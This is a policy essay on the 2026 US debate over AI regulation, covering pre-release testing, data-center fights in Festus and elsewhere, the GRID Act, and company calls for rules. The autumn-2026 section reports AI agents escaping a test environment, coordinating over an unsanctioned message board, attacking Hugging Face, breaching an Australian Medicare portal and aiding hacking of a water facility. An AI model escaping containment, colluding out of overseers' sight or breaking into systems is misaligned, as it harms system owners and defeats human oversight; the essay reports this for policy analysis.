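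The example is apt because the tax agency seldom had to refuse anybody. A group that waits three years for an answer may miss an election, and it can't easily appeal before the agency has decided. An AI developer would be even more vulnerable to delay, because a model can be out of date within months. A developer that wanted a quick answer might, without being told to, train its model to avoid opinions that the current administration dislikes. Kremer comes from the movement that the agency held up, so she has more reason than most to worry about the power she wants the government to have.

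But the government would still have this power if the proposal were rejected, because officials could already hold back a model under laws written for other purposes. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. Fortune (2026) described the administration as acting "with few rules or transparency", and officials had fewer limits than an approval statute could impose. Maginnis would be right to call this proof of the danger, but it is also a reason for anyone who shares his fear to want Congress to write rules.

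Maginnis recommends transparency, constitutional restraint, parental authority and local influence. These would help citizens judge AI companies, but none would stop a company from releasing a model that could help someone start an epidemic. He agrees that preventing such misuse is a national security concern.

### Thierer's case for markets

Adam Thierer, who supported preemption in 2025, opposes government control of AI in principle. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that progressives, populists and security hawks all wrongly assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He calls outright state ownership "hard" nationalization, and government shareholdings or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalization. He rejects both Sanders's proposal for the public to own half of the big AI companies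 and the idea of the government taking shares in some of them, which Trump's officials had discussed in preliminary talks.

His reason is that nobody knows in advance which designs and uses of AI will turn out best. Companies find out by trying different things and losing money on the bad ones. If the government owned the companies, officials would choose for political reasons which firms and methods to support.

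This is a strong argument against the nationalization option in the Risk Evaluation Act. It applies less directly to testing, which leaves companies to choose their own designs, and Thierer accepts "generally applicable regulations". But an approval rule that covered only frontier models would not be generally applicable, and it would let officials decide whether a particular product reached the market. Officials also tend to be too cautious, because the public blames them for a dangerous product they approved and rarely hears about a useful one they delayed.

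Thierer's approach would leave most AI risks to laws that punish harm after it happens. That works when the company can pay for the damage. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. If it would earn $1 billion from the release, it gains by going ahead, even though the expected damage is five times its profit. Liability is too weak a deterrent in such a case, and compensation can't undo deaths. If catastrophes of this size are impossible or far less likely, Thierer is right that approval would cost more than it saved.

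### A design that could answer them

Congress could limit the grounds on which an office may refuse a model. The law could list a few dangers that testers can check, such as help with biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and resistance to being shut down. It could also forbid officials from considering a model's political or religious opinions. Some proposals from the safety side are less careful. In May 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested reviewing models for self-replication, for their use in automating AI research, and for "manipulation and influence operations". Foreign governments do run influence operations, but an official could apply that label to any argument that persuades many people. Hawley's bill includes similarly vague categories, such as the labor market and civil liberties, but they would be less dangerous because the bill lets nobody refuse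 a model.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that a state board approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that a censor must carry the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed time and get a prompt ruling from a judge. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects an AI model, but Congress could adopt the same rules anyway. If the office missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. A developer in the position of the Tea Party groups would then know how long the office could take and could go to a judge.

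An understaffed office facing a deadline would let dangerous models through by running out of time. The Risk Evaluation Act sets up a demanding program with no new money, so it would need funding before adding a deadline would be safe.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. In September 2026 a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the administration to publish its confidential framework for reviewing models. The coalition warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage small and open-source developers and lead to regulatory capture. The government can publish its standards, how long each review took and its reasons for refusing a model. A judge can privately read what can't be published, such as instructions for making a weapon.

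Congress would also have to choose who decides. Americans for Responsible Innovation would rely on CAISI's expertise until Congress created a dedicated agency. CAISI already tests models, but it is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire. A bipartisan commission would be harder for one president to use against critics, though Trump has fired Democratic members of several such bodies.

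Such a law would meet much of Maginnis's objection, because he fears official discretion and the law would leave little of it. Congress would also have to drop nationalization from the options, exempt smaller models and let the law expire unless tests had found real dangers to meet Thierer's objection. He might still oppose the law, since he trusts markets to find mistakes and doubts that officials can. The May signers would have to accept a weaker power than they asked for, under which the government could lose in court and a model they considered dangerous could go on sale.

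## Work and data centers: the economic argument of 2026

Data centers, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run AI models, are much more visible to voters than the models themselves, which were the concern of the campaign for government testing. In 2026, disputes over data centers brought the argument about AI to town councils. *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley's (2026) essay for The Free Press, opens with one of those councils and makes his fullest economic case for public control.

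### The vote in Festus

Festus is a Missouri city of about 12,000 people, half an hour south of St. Louis. In Hawley's account, hundreds of residents packed a school gym to ask how a $6 billion data center would affect their energy bills, land values and water. The council cited the developer's promises and approved the project. A few weeks later, voters removed every incumbent on the ballot.

Local reporting supports nearly all of this. The council voted 6–2 on March 30 for an agreement with the developer, CRG, and all four members up for reelection lost on April 7, according to Leader Publications' *Jefferson County voters pass property tax freeze; Arnold, Festus incumbents ousted*. The election was eight days after the vote, not a few weeks. The four incumbents together received 456 votes out of 2,126 ballots, and turnout was more than double the previous year's. But one of them, Brian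 Wehner, had voted against the agreement, and three of the six members who voted for it kept their seats because they weren't up for reelection.

Wehner's defeat suggests that people were angry about more than one vote. The council had approved several earlier steps unanimously, according to KCUR's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026). Dan Moore, one of the winners, blamed a lack of transparency and a feeling that the council ignored complaints. Opponents often cited public records in which city officials called them "uneducated". In March, the mayor, Sam Richards, had called them a vocal minority, according to Audacy's *Festus Voters Oust Councilmen Amidst Data Center Fight*. The result is strong evidence against that description, although most residents did not vote.

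The data center project continued after the election. In June the new council voted 4–3 against holding recall elections for Richards and the three remaining supporters (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). On August 31 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the recalls. CRG (2026) presented a smaller design with wider setbacks, and its president hoped to start building in November (Carbery, *CRG hopes to begin data center work in November*). In September the council approved engineering work on the city's water system for the project. Opponents are suing the city and CRG, and the court plans to hear arguments for summary judgment on December 10 (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*).

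Festus therefore fits the accountability argument less neatly than Hawley implies. An elected council approved the data center, and voters removed half of that council within days. Conservatives had defended this power in the fight over state AI laws. But residents learned too little before the council's vote and couldn't easily undo an agreement after it.

### Work as a calling

Hawley starts with jobs. He uses the Puritan word "calling" for labor that supports a family, builds a community and makes a person independent. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would replace only the wage. Hawley goes further and says that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem. Bill Gates predicts that AI will leave people unneeded "for most things", which Hawley calls "a crisis of meaning".

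There is good evidence that people lose more than income when they lose a job. The economists Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, using surveys that followed the same Germans for several years, found in 1998 that unemployment lowered men's satisfaction with life far more than the lost pay could explain. But in 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became much happier when they officially retired, though their daily lives barely changed. Apparently they had been unhappy because they weren't doing what others expected of people their age. If AI left most people without jobs, that expectation might fade, and a basic income would look better than Hawley allows.

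His claim that the payment itself does harm has weaker support. In a large American trial, which Sam Altman helped fund, 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years. The researchers reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group, which is a small effect. The recipients also lived in an economy with plenty of jobs, so the trial can't show how people would respond if their occupations disappeared.

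A calling doesn't have to be a paid job, either. Puritan ministers considered running a household a calling, and a basic income would help a mother who wants to stay home with her children, a choice social conservatives usually praise. Hawley could answer that her family would then depend on a government check, paid for by taxing a few very rich companies. Independence is probably the strongest argument for his position, because it doesn't require him to show that people without jobs must be unhappy.

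### Counting the jobs

Hawley wants the government to find out what is happening in the job market and help workers adapt. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which he introduced with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require every publicly traded company and federal agency to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would state how many people they had laid off substantially because of AI, how many they had hired because of it, how many positions they had decided not to refill, and how many workers they were retraining. The department would publish the data and, twice a year, an analysis of the net effect. It would also decide which large private companies had to report.

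This is disclosure, the lightest form of public control, and employers would decide what counts as "substantially" due to AI. Suppose a software tool does half the work of an insurer's 100 claims clerks, and the insurer doesn't replace the ten who leave that year. It should report ten unfilled positions, but it could blame slow business instead. A rival that lost customers to the insurer's cheaper service and laid off 20 people could report nothing. The text sets no penalty for a false or missing report.

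Hawley said in the announcement from Senator Warner's office (2025) that experts thought AI could drive unemployment to 10–20 percent in five years. A year later, in November 2026, the unemployment rate was 4.0 percent, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centers was 319,000 jobs above trend.

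By these figures, the building boom has so far employed more Americans than companies say AI has displaced. The gains don't necessarily offset the losses, because a laid-off graphic designer in Chicago can't easily become an electrician in Texas, and construction jobs end when the building is finished. The layoff count may also be too low, because companies can quietly cut jobs by not hiring, or too high, because they can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Hawley's forecast has four years left, but nothing like it had appeared in the national figures by late 2026. His bill is a reasonable response to that uncertainty, since it would replace company announcements with regular data.

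### What the GRID Act would require

On data centers, Hawley argues that companies should pay the costs they impose on others. Most free-market economists would agree, so this part of his argument relies least on populism. The bill he and Blumenthal introduced in February is more drastic than that principle. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, covers data centers that demand at least 20 megawatts, roughly as much power as 16,000 average American homes, except those run by certain federal agencies or their contractors.

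Starting 180 days after enactment, nobody could build or operate a covered data center unless all its power, including backup power, came from sources separate from the public grid. An existing data center could stay on the grid for up to ten years after enactment, but only if it had a certificate, renewed each year, showing that it did not raise other customers' electricity rates. The energy secretary would issue the certificate and would have to put households ahead of other customers. A company could qualify by paying credits that offset its effect on rates.

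The minimum fine is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A 20-megawatt data center running all year uses 175,200 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $12 million at $70 per megawatt-hour, so no company of that size would risk the fine.

The bill would also make companies disclose their expected power and water use, their land purchases, and their deals with utilities and governments. Disclosure would have helped the people of Festus more directly than the electricity rules, since secrecy was one of their main complaints. Hawley's essay also calls for binding protection of local water, but the bill only requires companies to disclose their expected water use.

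Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told Axios in *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) that the bill's merit is its simplicity. Utilities can't shift the cost of connecting new data centers to the public if they are barred from connecting them. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy worried that the bill would stall projects already in development, because financing tightens when the power supply is uncertain. The bill's text supports his concern, since it treats a half-built data center as new and gives it only the 180 days before the ban begins, not the ten years available to those already running. Craig Lawrence, an energy investor, doubted that the bill was constitutional, because states regulate utilities. He may be wrong, because Congress has broad power over interstate commerce. But the bill would stop a state from connecting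 a data center it wanted, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's defense of state power over AI.

Independent power also causes local problems. In Memphis, Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its data center, and neighbors objected to the pollution. The GRID Act would require such plants to obey existing environmental laws, but it would probably lead companies to build more of them. The plants would also compete with households for natural gas, and the certificates cover only electricity rates, not gas prices.

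Near the end of his essay, Hawley writes that "a country governed by experts is not a republic". This conflicts with the GRID Act, which would need experts at the Energy Department to study peak demand, losses in local distribution lines and prices at particular points on the grid. His attack on experts also conflicted with his 2023 licensing proposal. The slogan makes more sense as a claim about who should choose the goal. Congress would decide that households shouldn't subsidize data centers, and engineers would measure whether they do. A government office that tested AI models could work the same way, so the slogan is compatible with the expert bodies Hawley has proposed elsewhere.

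### Do data centers raise household bills?

The effect of data centers on electricity prices depends largely on whether the local grid has power to spare. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to see average prices fall after adjusting for inflation. Utilities there could spread the fixed cost of plants and wires over more sales.

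Where power is scarce, new demand raises the price for everyone. PJM, a grid operator serving 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia, holds auctions that set what customers pay power plants to be available during peak demand. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for 2025–26, or 63 percent, to data centers. That is about $139 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it.

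Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In December 2024, its legislative audit commission found that utilities had so far divided costs fairly among customers. But it estimated that if demand kept growing, a typical household served by the state's largest utility could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, before inflation.

Hawley's concern is therefore well founded for crowded grids, including the one that serves most of Ohio. A general ban on connecting new data centers would also give up the savings large customers can bring elsewhere. The GRID Act's yearly certificate is better designed, because it depends on whether a particular data center raises rates, but the bill limits it to data centers already in operation and ends it after ten years.

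### Melugin's reply

Jessica Melugin, who directs the Center for Technology and Innovation at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to Hawley in a radio interview. She called his concerns real and his questions legitimate, but disagreed with his conclusion that the government should control AI development (Chicago's Morning Answer, *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*). She thinks Hawley, like Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, overestimates how well any official can predict the future or remove risk.

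Melugin said much of the worry about water is based on bad information, and that a data center uses about as much as a golf course. This is fair for many sites, and the Virginia commission found that most data centers there used no more water than a large office building. But a large new user can strain a small water system even if its share of national consumption is tiny. Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed nearly a billion gallons in 2023, enough for six or seven golf courses in the Southwest by the company's own comparison. Melugin also pointed out that the industry is moving to closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water and which CRG has promised in Festus. Such systems often need more electricity, so a town may save water but use more power.

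Her best evidence is on taxes. She said data centers had significantly reduced residents' property tax bills in Loudoun County, Virginia, near her home. The Virginia commission found that in places with established data center industries, the centers supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue. Greg Camp, then the city administrator of Festus, told St. Louis Public Radio that the revenue would be unlike anything the city had seen. Some cities give up part of this revenue through tax breaks. In Independence, Missouri, voters removed council members who had granted them to a data center, according to KBIA (2026).

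The argument that data centers create permanent jobs is weaker. A typical Virginia data center employs about 50 people full time, though up to 1,500 may work there at the peak of construction. A data center may help a town fund a new school, but it is unlikely to replace the jobs lost when a factory closes.

Melugin compared the opposition in Festus to how people feel about living near a prison, a dump or an airport. Somebody has to live near these things, and the protesters use services that depend on data centers. If every town can refuse, the country may build too few data centers even when the total benefits exceed the harm. But a local veto also gives developers a reason to offer better terms, and Hawley's rules on power would remove one cause of the resistance.

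She also agreed with her host that even half a percentage point of extra growth from AI would greatly help Social Security and Medicare. After eight years, the economy would be about 4 percent larger than if it had grown at 2 percent a year. But Social Security depends mainly on taxes on wages. If AI raises profits while holding down pay, the program gains much less, so her point partly depends on Hawley's question about workers.

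Melugin's distrust of officials applies more to licensing AI models than to a rule about electricity costs. A regulator can make a company pay for a new substation without predicting how AI will develop. Melugin could still object to the GRID Act because it prescribes how companies must get their power, when Congress could simply make them pay the costs.

### The ballot measures of November 3

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers in the November 2026 elections, and 40 went against the industry (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Redbud Consulting counted 45 measures, and all but the same one went against the industry (Rogelberg 2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*). Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $15 billion campus, had already voted to restrict future projects on the same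 day as the Festus election (Tomich 2026, *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*).

The November measures varied in strength. Voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. Other measures set zoning requirements or required a local vote on any project above a certain size or level of power or water use (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), so a small facility for a hospital or a bank could still open there. Some votes were only advisory, including one in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80 percent said no when asked whether the council should approve data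 centers for AI (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*).

The industry's one victory came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people. Residents had learned of a planned data center roughly three weeks before construction began, and the mayors of Harwood and nearby Fargo had signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer, Applied Digital. In November the town voted 325 to 105 against requiring independent reviews, public hearings and written findings for large projects, including data centers and other businesses. The measure would not have affected the data center already under construction. Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, denied that the measure was a referendum on data centers and said its requirements would have been too expensive for a city of Harwood's size.

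### A vote on a building

*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that people who voted against data centers were concerned about energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental groups had campaigned against for years. These votes don't show what people think about requiring approval before AI models are released. A farmer could vote for a ban on data centers because of the noise and still want American developers to release models as fast as they can. A neighbor who favors strict federal testing could vote against the ban because the school needs money. The NBC exit poll result that Gage cites doesn't help much, because it combines AI and data centers in one answer.

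The measures also don't affect the decisions that public control of AI is supposed to govern. A town can keep out data centers, but its residents will use the same chatbots as everyone else, trained on the same data and released on the same day. If enough towns refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow the largest training runs but would also slow medical research and ordinary business software. Developers could also look for land in another county or country.

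The campaigns do share one grievance with the wider movement. Residents of Festus and Harwood complained that officials and a company had settled something important before telling them, and conservatives who want to know how a model was tested make a similar complaint. The GRID Act's disclosure rules would address the residents' complaint, but voters who want disclosure about AI models would still need a state legislature or Congress to require it.

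## Autumn 2026: the companies ask for rules and the right divides

On September 12, 2026, about seven weeks before the November ballot measures, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with him on social media the same day, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Populists had argued since 2025 that nobody should trust these companies to police themselves, and conservatives had to decide how to respond now that the companies seemed to agree.

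### What the executives asked for

Amodei argued that models were improving too quickly for researchers to keep the risks under control. He asked for independent auditors to check whether companies met safety standards, and for countries to cooperate on rules. In January he had asked for less, calling transparency legislation the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He had moved from disclosure toward testing, a stronger form of public control. Slowing development would go further than either, because it would affect what a developer builds next.

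The others committed to less. According to Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Musk replied only "Dario is right", without saying which law he would accept.

The appeal followed a summer of safety incidents at AI companies. On July 21 OpenAI reported that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. In the days before the essay, an Anthropic employee quit over safety, and Anthropic revealed that people had used its chatbot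 to try to make biological weapons.

Amodei had also lost patience with politics. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

### How Republicans answered

Trump rejected the appeal. On September 14 he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

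Vice President Vance was suspicious for a different reason. He said the same day that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it looked like "a bit of a trojan horse", according to Rupar's (2026) transcription. Times of Oman (2026) headlined his message to the companies *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*.

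These two objections don't fit together well. If strict rules would bankrupt the companies, as Trump believes, the executives asking for them are probably not scheming for profit. The rules can only be a Trojan horse if they would benefit the companies. Both men might be right about different rules, since a mild rule could protect a large company and a harsh one could ruin it. Representative Jay Obernolte thought Trump was objecting only to excessive regulation.

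Vance was open to legislation and wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). But he rejected a slowdown and said Americans "should not be scared", as Sunil (2026) reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. On October 2 he compared the push to regulate AI with the official response to COVID-19, according to the Russian newspaper Ведомости's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026). Many conservatives remember officials using fear during the pandemic to justify closing schools and churches, so for them the comparison is a strong argument against acting in alarm.

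His Frankenstein remark could support a quite different policy. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein makes a creature and abandons it, and other people die as a result. A populist can agree that the makers are to blame and conclude that the law should hold them liable.

The Republican leaders in Congress were milder than Trump. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that at least "light touch" regulation would eventually be necessary, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). On the night of the executives' appeal, he talked with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about legislation they were working on. He thought Congress could guard against the most serious threats without costing the country its lead, according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson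 preferred a voluntary framework. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and signaled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after Election Day.

Other Republicans doubted that Congress could do the job. Ralph Norman of South Carolina called the subject too complex to legislate on by the end of the year. Rick Scott of Florida pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget. John Kennedy of Louisiana still planned to offer a measure requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down, though a single senator's objection could have blocked it.

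Hawley was already investigating OpenAI over the attack by its agents. He and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in a letter for a vote on their Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit powerful models for federal testing. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, as quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Because they cited the rogue agents rather than the executives' warnings, their case didn't depend on whether Amodei was sincere.

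### Regulatory capture as an argument

Representative Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican, explained the suspicion most directly. He distrusted big companies that "leverage big government to suppress competition", as quoted by Prior (2026), in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Following a safety rule costs money, and much of the cost is the same for a large company as for a small one.
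2. A large company can therefore bear the rule more easily, and some small rivals will give up or never start.
3. Regulators depend on the large companies for technical knowledge, so those companies can shape the rule to suit their own products.
4. The large companies may gain more from weaker competition than they spend on following the rule.
5. Their request for a rule is therefore poor evidence that the public needs it.

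If every frontier developer had to pay for a $20 million audit each year, the audit would cost 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million. Something similar happened in the tobacco industry in 2009, when Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Its smaller rivals opposed the law, partly because limits on advertising make it hard to challenge the leading brand.

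Congress can weaken the second step by exempting small developers, as California's law on frontier models does for its heaviest duties, but an exemption doesn't help with the third. For example, a company that runs its models on computers it controls can easily comply with a rule that developers must be able to switch off their models, but a company that publishes its models for anyone to download can't recall the copies. Such a rule would favor Anthropic over an open-weight rival even if everyone who wrote it cared only about safety.

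More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defenses and transparency. Amodei doubts this, according to a Chinese-language report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. He may be right, since users can remove the safeguards from such models, but his safety views on this question coincide with his company's interests, so Congress should examine his advice on it with particular care.

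### How to tell a sincere request

Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, said that any of the executives "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own companies, so "there's something else going on there".

The executives can reasonably answer that if one developer delays a model by six months on its own, it loses customers to its rivals and the public is hardly safer, because the rivals release theirs. A factory owner can likewise want a law that makes every factory install filters without wanting to be the only one who buys them. Antitrust law also makes it hard for developers to agree to slow down together, because it restricts deals between competitors to hold back their products. But someone who really believed the next model might kill millions of people would not build it to protect market share, so Downing's test is more informative about an executive who predicts catastrophe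 than about one who worries about hacking.

A company's request for rules is more credible if it supports terms that could hurt it, such as fines, liability for its own accidents, and exemptions for small rivals. It also helps if the company's political spending matches its public statements. Anthropic, for example, has funded a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has personally helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation, though OpenAI itself has not. Anthropic's donation doesn't prove that its motives are pure, because a company can also spend money to get rules that suit it.

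Amodei's consistency is also some evidence that he is sincere. He was asking for legislation months before the summer's incidents, so he didn't invent his concern to distract from them. Quartz thought his January essay also read as a "positioning statement" for his company. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejected the suspicion that Amodei was protecting his market position, because Amodei takes opposing arguments seriously and concedes where he might be wrong. Arguing fairly is weaker evidence of sincerity than making a sacrifice, though.

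People can also ask for a good rule from bad motives. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors. The bootleggers' support is a reason to check the details of the law, but the Baptists may still be right about drink. Likewise, Vance's suspicion is a much better argument for keeping the companies from drafting the rules than for having no rules.

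### The White House commitment of September 29

On September 29 Trump and Johnson met the executives at the White House. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Brockman signed a two-page agreement with Trump. It is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

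According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they don't break into other systems. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor is to check it again. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive all the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

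Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The agreement is not legally enforceable. Trump suggested a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

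The design resembles the way American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. After Enron collapsed, Congress strengthened that system with a 2002 law under which executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison and a separate oversight board inspects the auditors. The White House commitment has similar layers of checks but no such penalties.

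Defenders of the commitment can say that it took effect at once, whereas Congress might have needed years, and that companies know their own systems best. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But the commitment gives voters no new power. They can't remove the auditor or the directors, and a company that breaks its promise faces no set penalty.

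The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so "super intelligence" in a federal document can now refer to an ordinary chatbot.

### The hearing of September 30

Hawley held his hearing on AI agents the next day, as chairman of a Senate homeland security subcommittee. He cited attacks on the Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Australian government, companies and universities. He wanted the law to treat agents like any other product. Roll Call quoted him as saying that if a recklessly made agent shuts down a hospital or a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible".

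He had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of recent meetings with members of Congress. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned against relying on voluntary promises that might turn out to be "empty declarations". Most of the Republicans stayed closer to Trump's position, though Ashley Moody of Florida asked the witnesses about requiring companies to report incidents.

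By October 1 Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to the Chinese-language report, an agent's operator would be civilly and criminally liable for knowingly letting it recklessly cause damage by hacking. Its developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

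Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the senators about a case that shows why the bill has two parts. An AI model had guided an attacker into the control network of a water facility, where the model tried more than 2,800 login attacks. The attacker is plainly guilty under existing law. The bill would let a court consider whether the developer was careless to sell a model that could do this.

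Hawley's bill would be harder for companies to capture than an agency, because judges and juries would apply it and no official would have to approve products. It could still favor large companies, which can afford lawyers and insurance that start-ups can't.

### The Medicare breach under both answers

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Mascellino counts it among the incidents in which models reached beyond a test environment. If so, OpenAI both built the agent and ran it.

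If the White House commitment had already been in force, OpenAI would have had to monitor the agent and keep it out of other people's systems. After the breach, its internal team and outside auditor should have found out why the controls failed, and the board's committee should have had them repaired. But none of the four layers includes a duty to tell Australia, so OpenAI could have kept all four promises after the breach and still stayed silent until September.

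Existing bans on unfair and deceptive business practices may be an exception. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that these bans could apply to AI companies. A company that publicly promises audits and then skips them may have deceived its customers, and the Federal Trade Commission could sue. But the commission protects consumers, and its case would be about the broken promise, not the damage in Australia.

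Under Hawley's bill, OpenAI would have had a legal reason to prevent the breach. The hacking law already lets victims sue for the costs of investigating and repairing a breach if they exceed $5,000 in a year. For example, if Australian officials spent $2 million finding out what the agent had accessed and securing the portal, and a court found OpenAI liable, the company would owe the $2 million. Patients would probably get nothing for the mere exposure of their records, because in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) the Supreme Court read the law's terms for harm as concerned with technological damage, such as corrupted files, rather than misuse of information.

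For a company with billions in revenue, $2 million is trivial. Liability is generally a weak deterrent when an accident does little harm but reveals a serious danger. Here, the damages depend on what happened in Australia, not on what the same agent might have done in a hospital's network. The threat of prison is a much stronger deterrent, but prosecutors would have more to prove.

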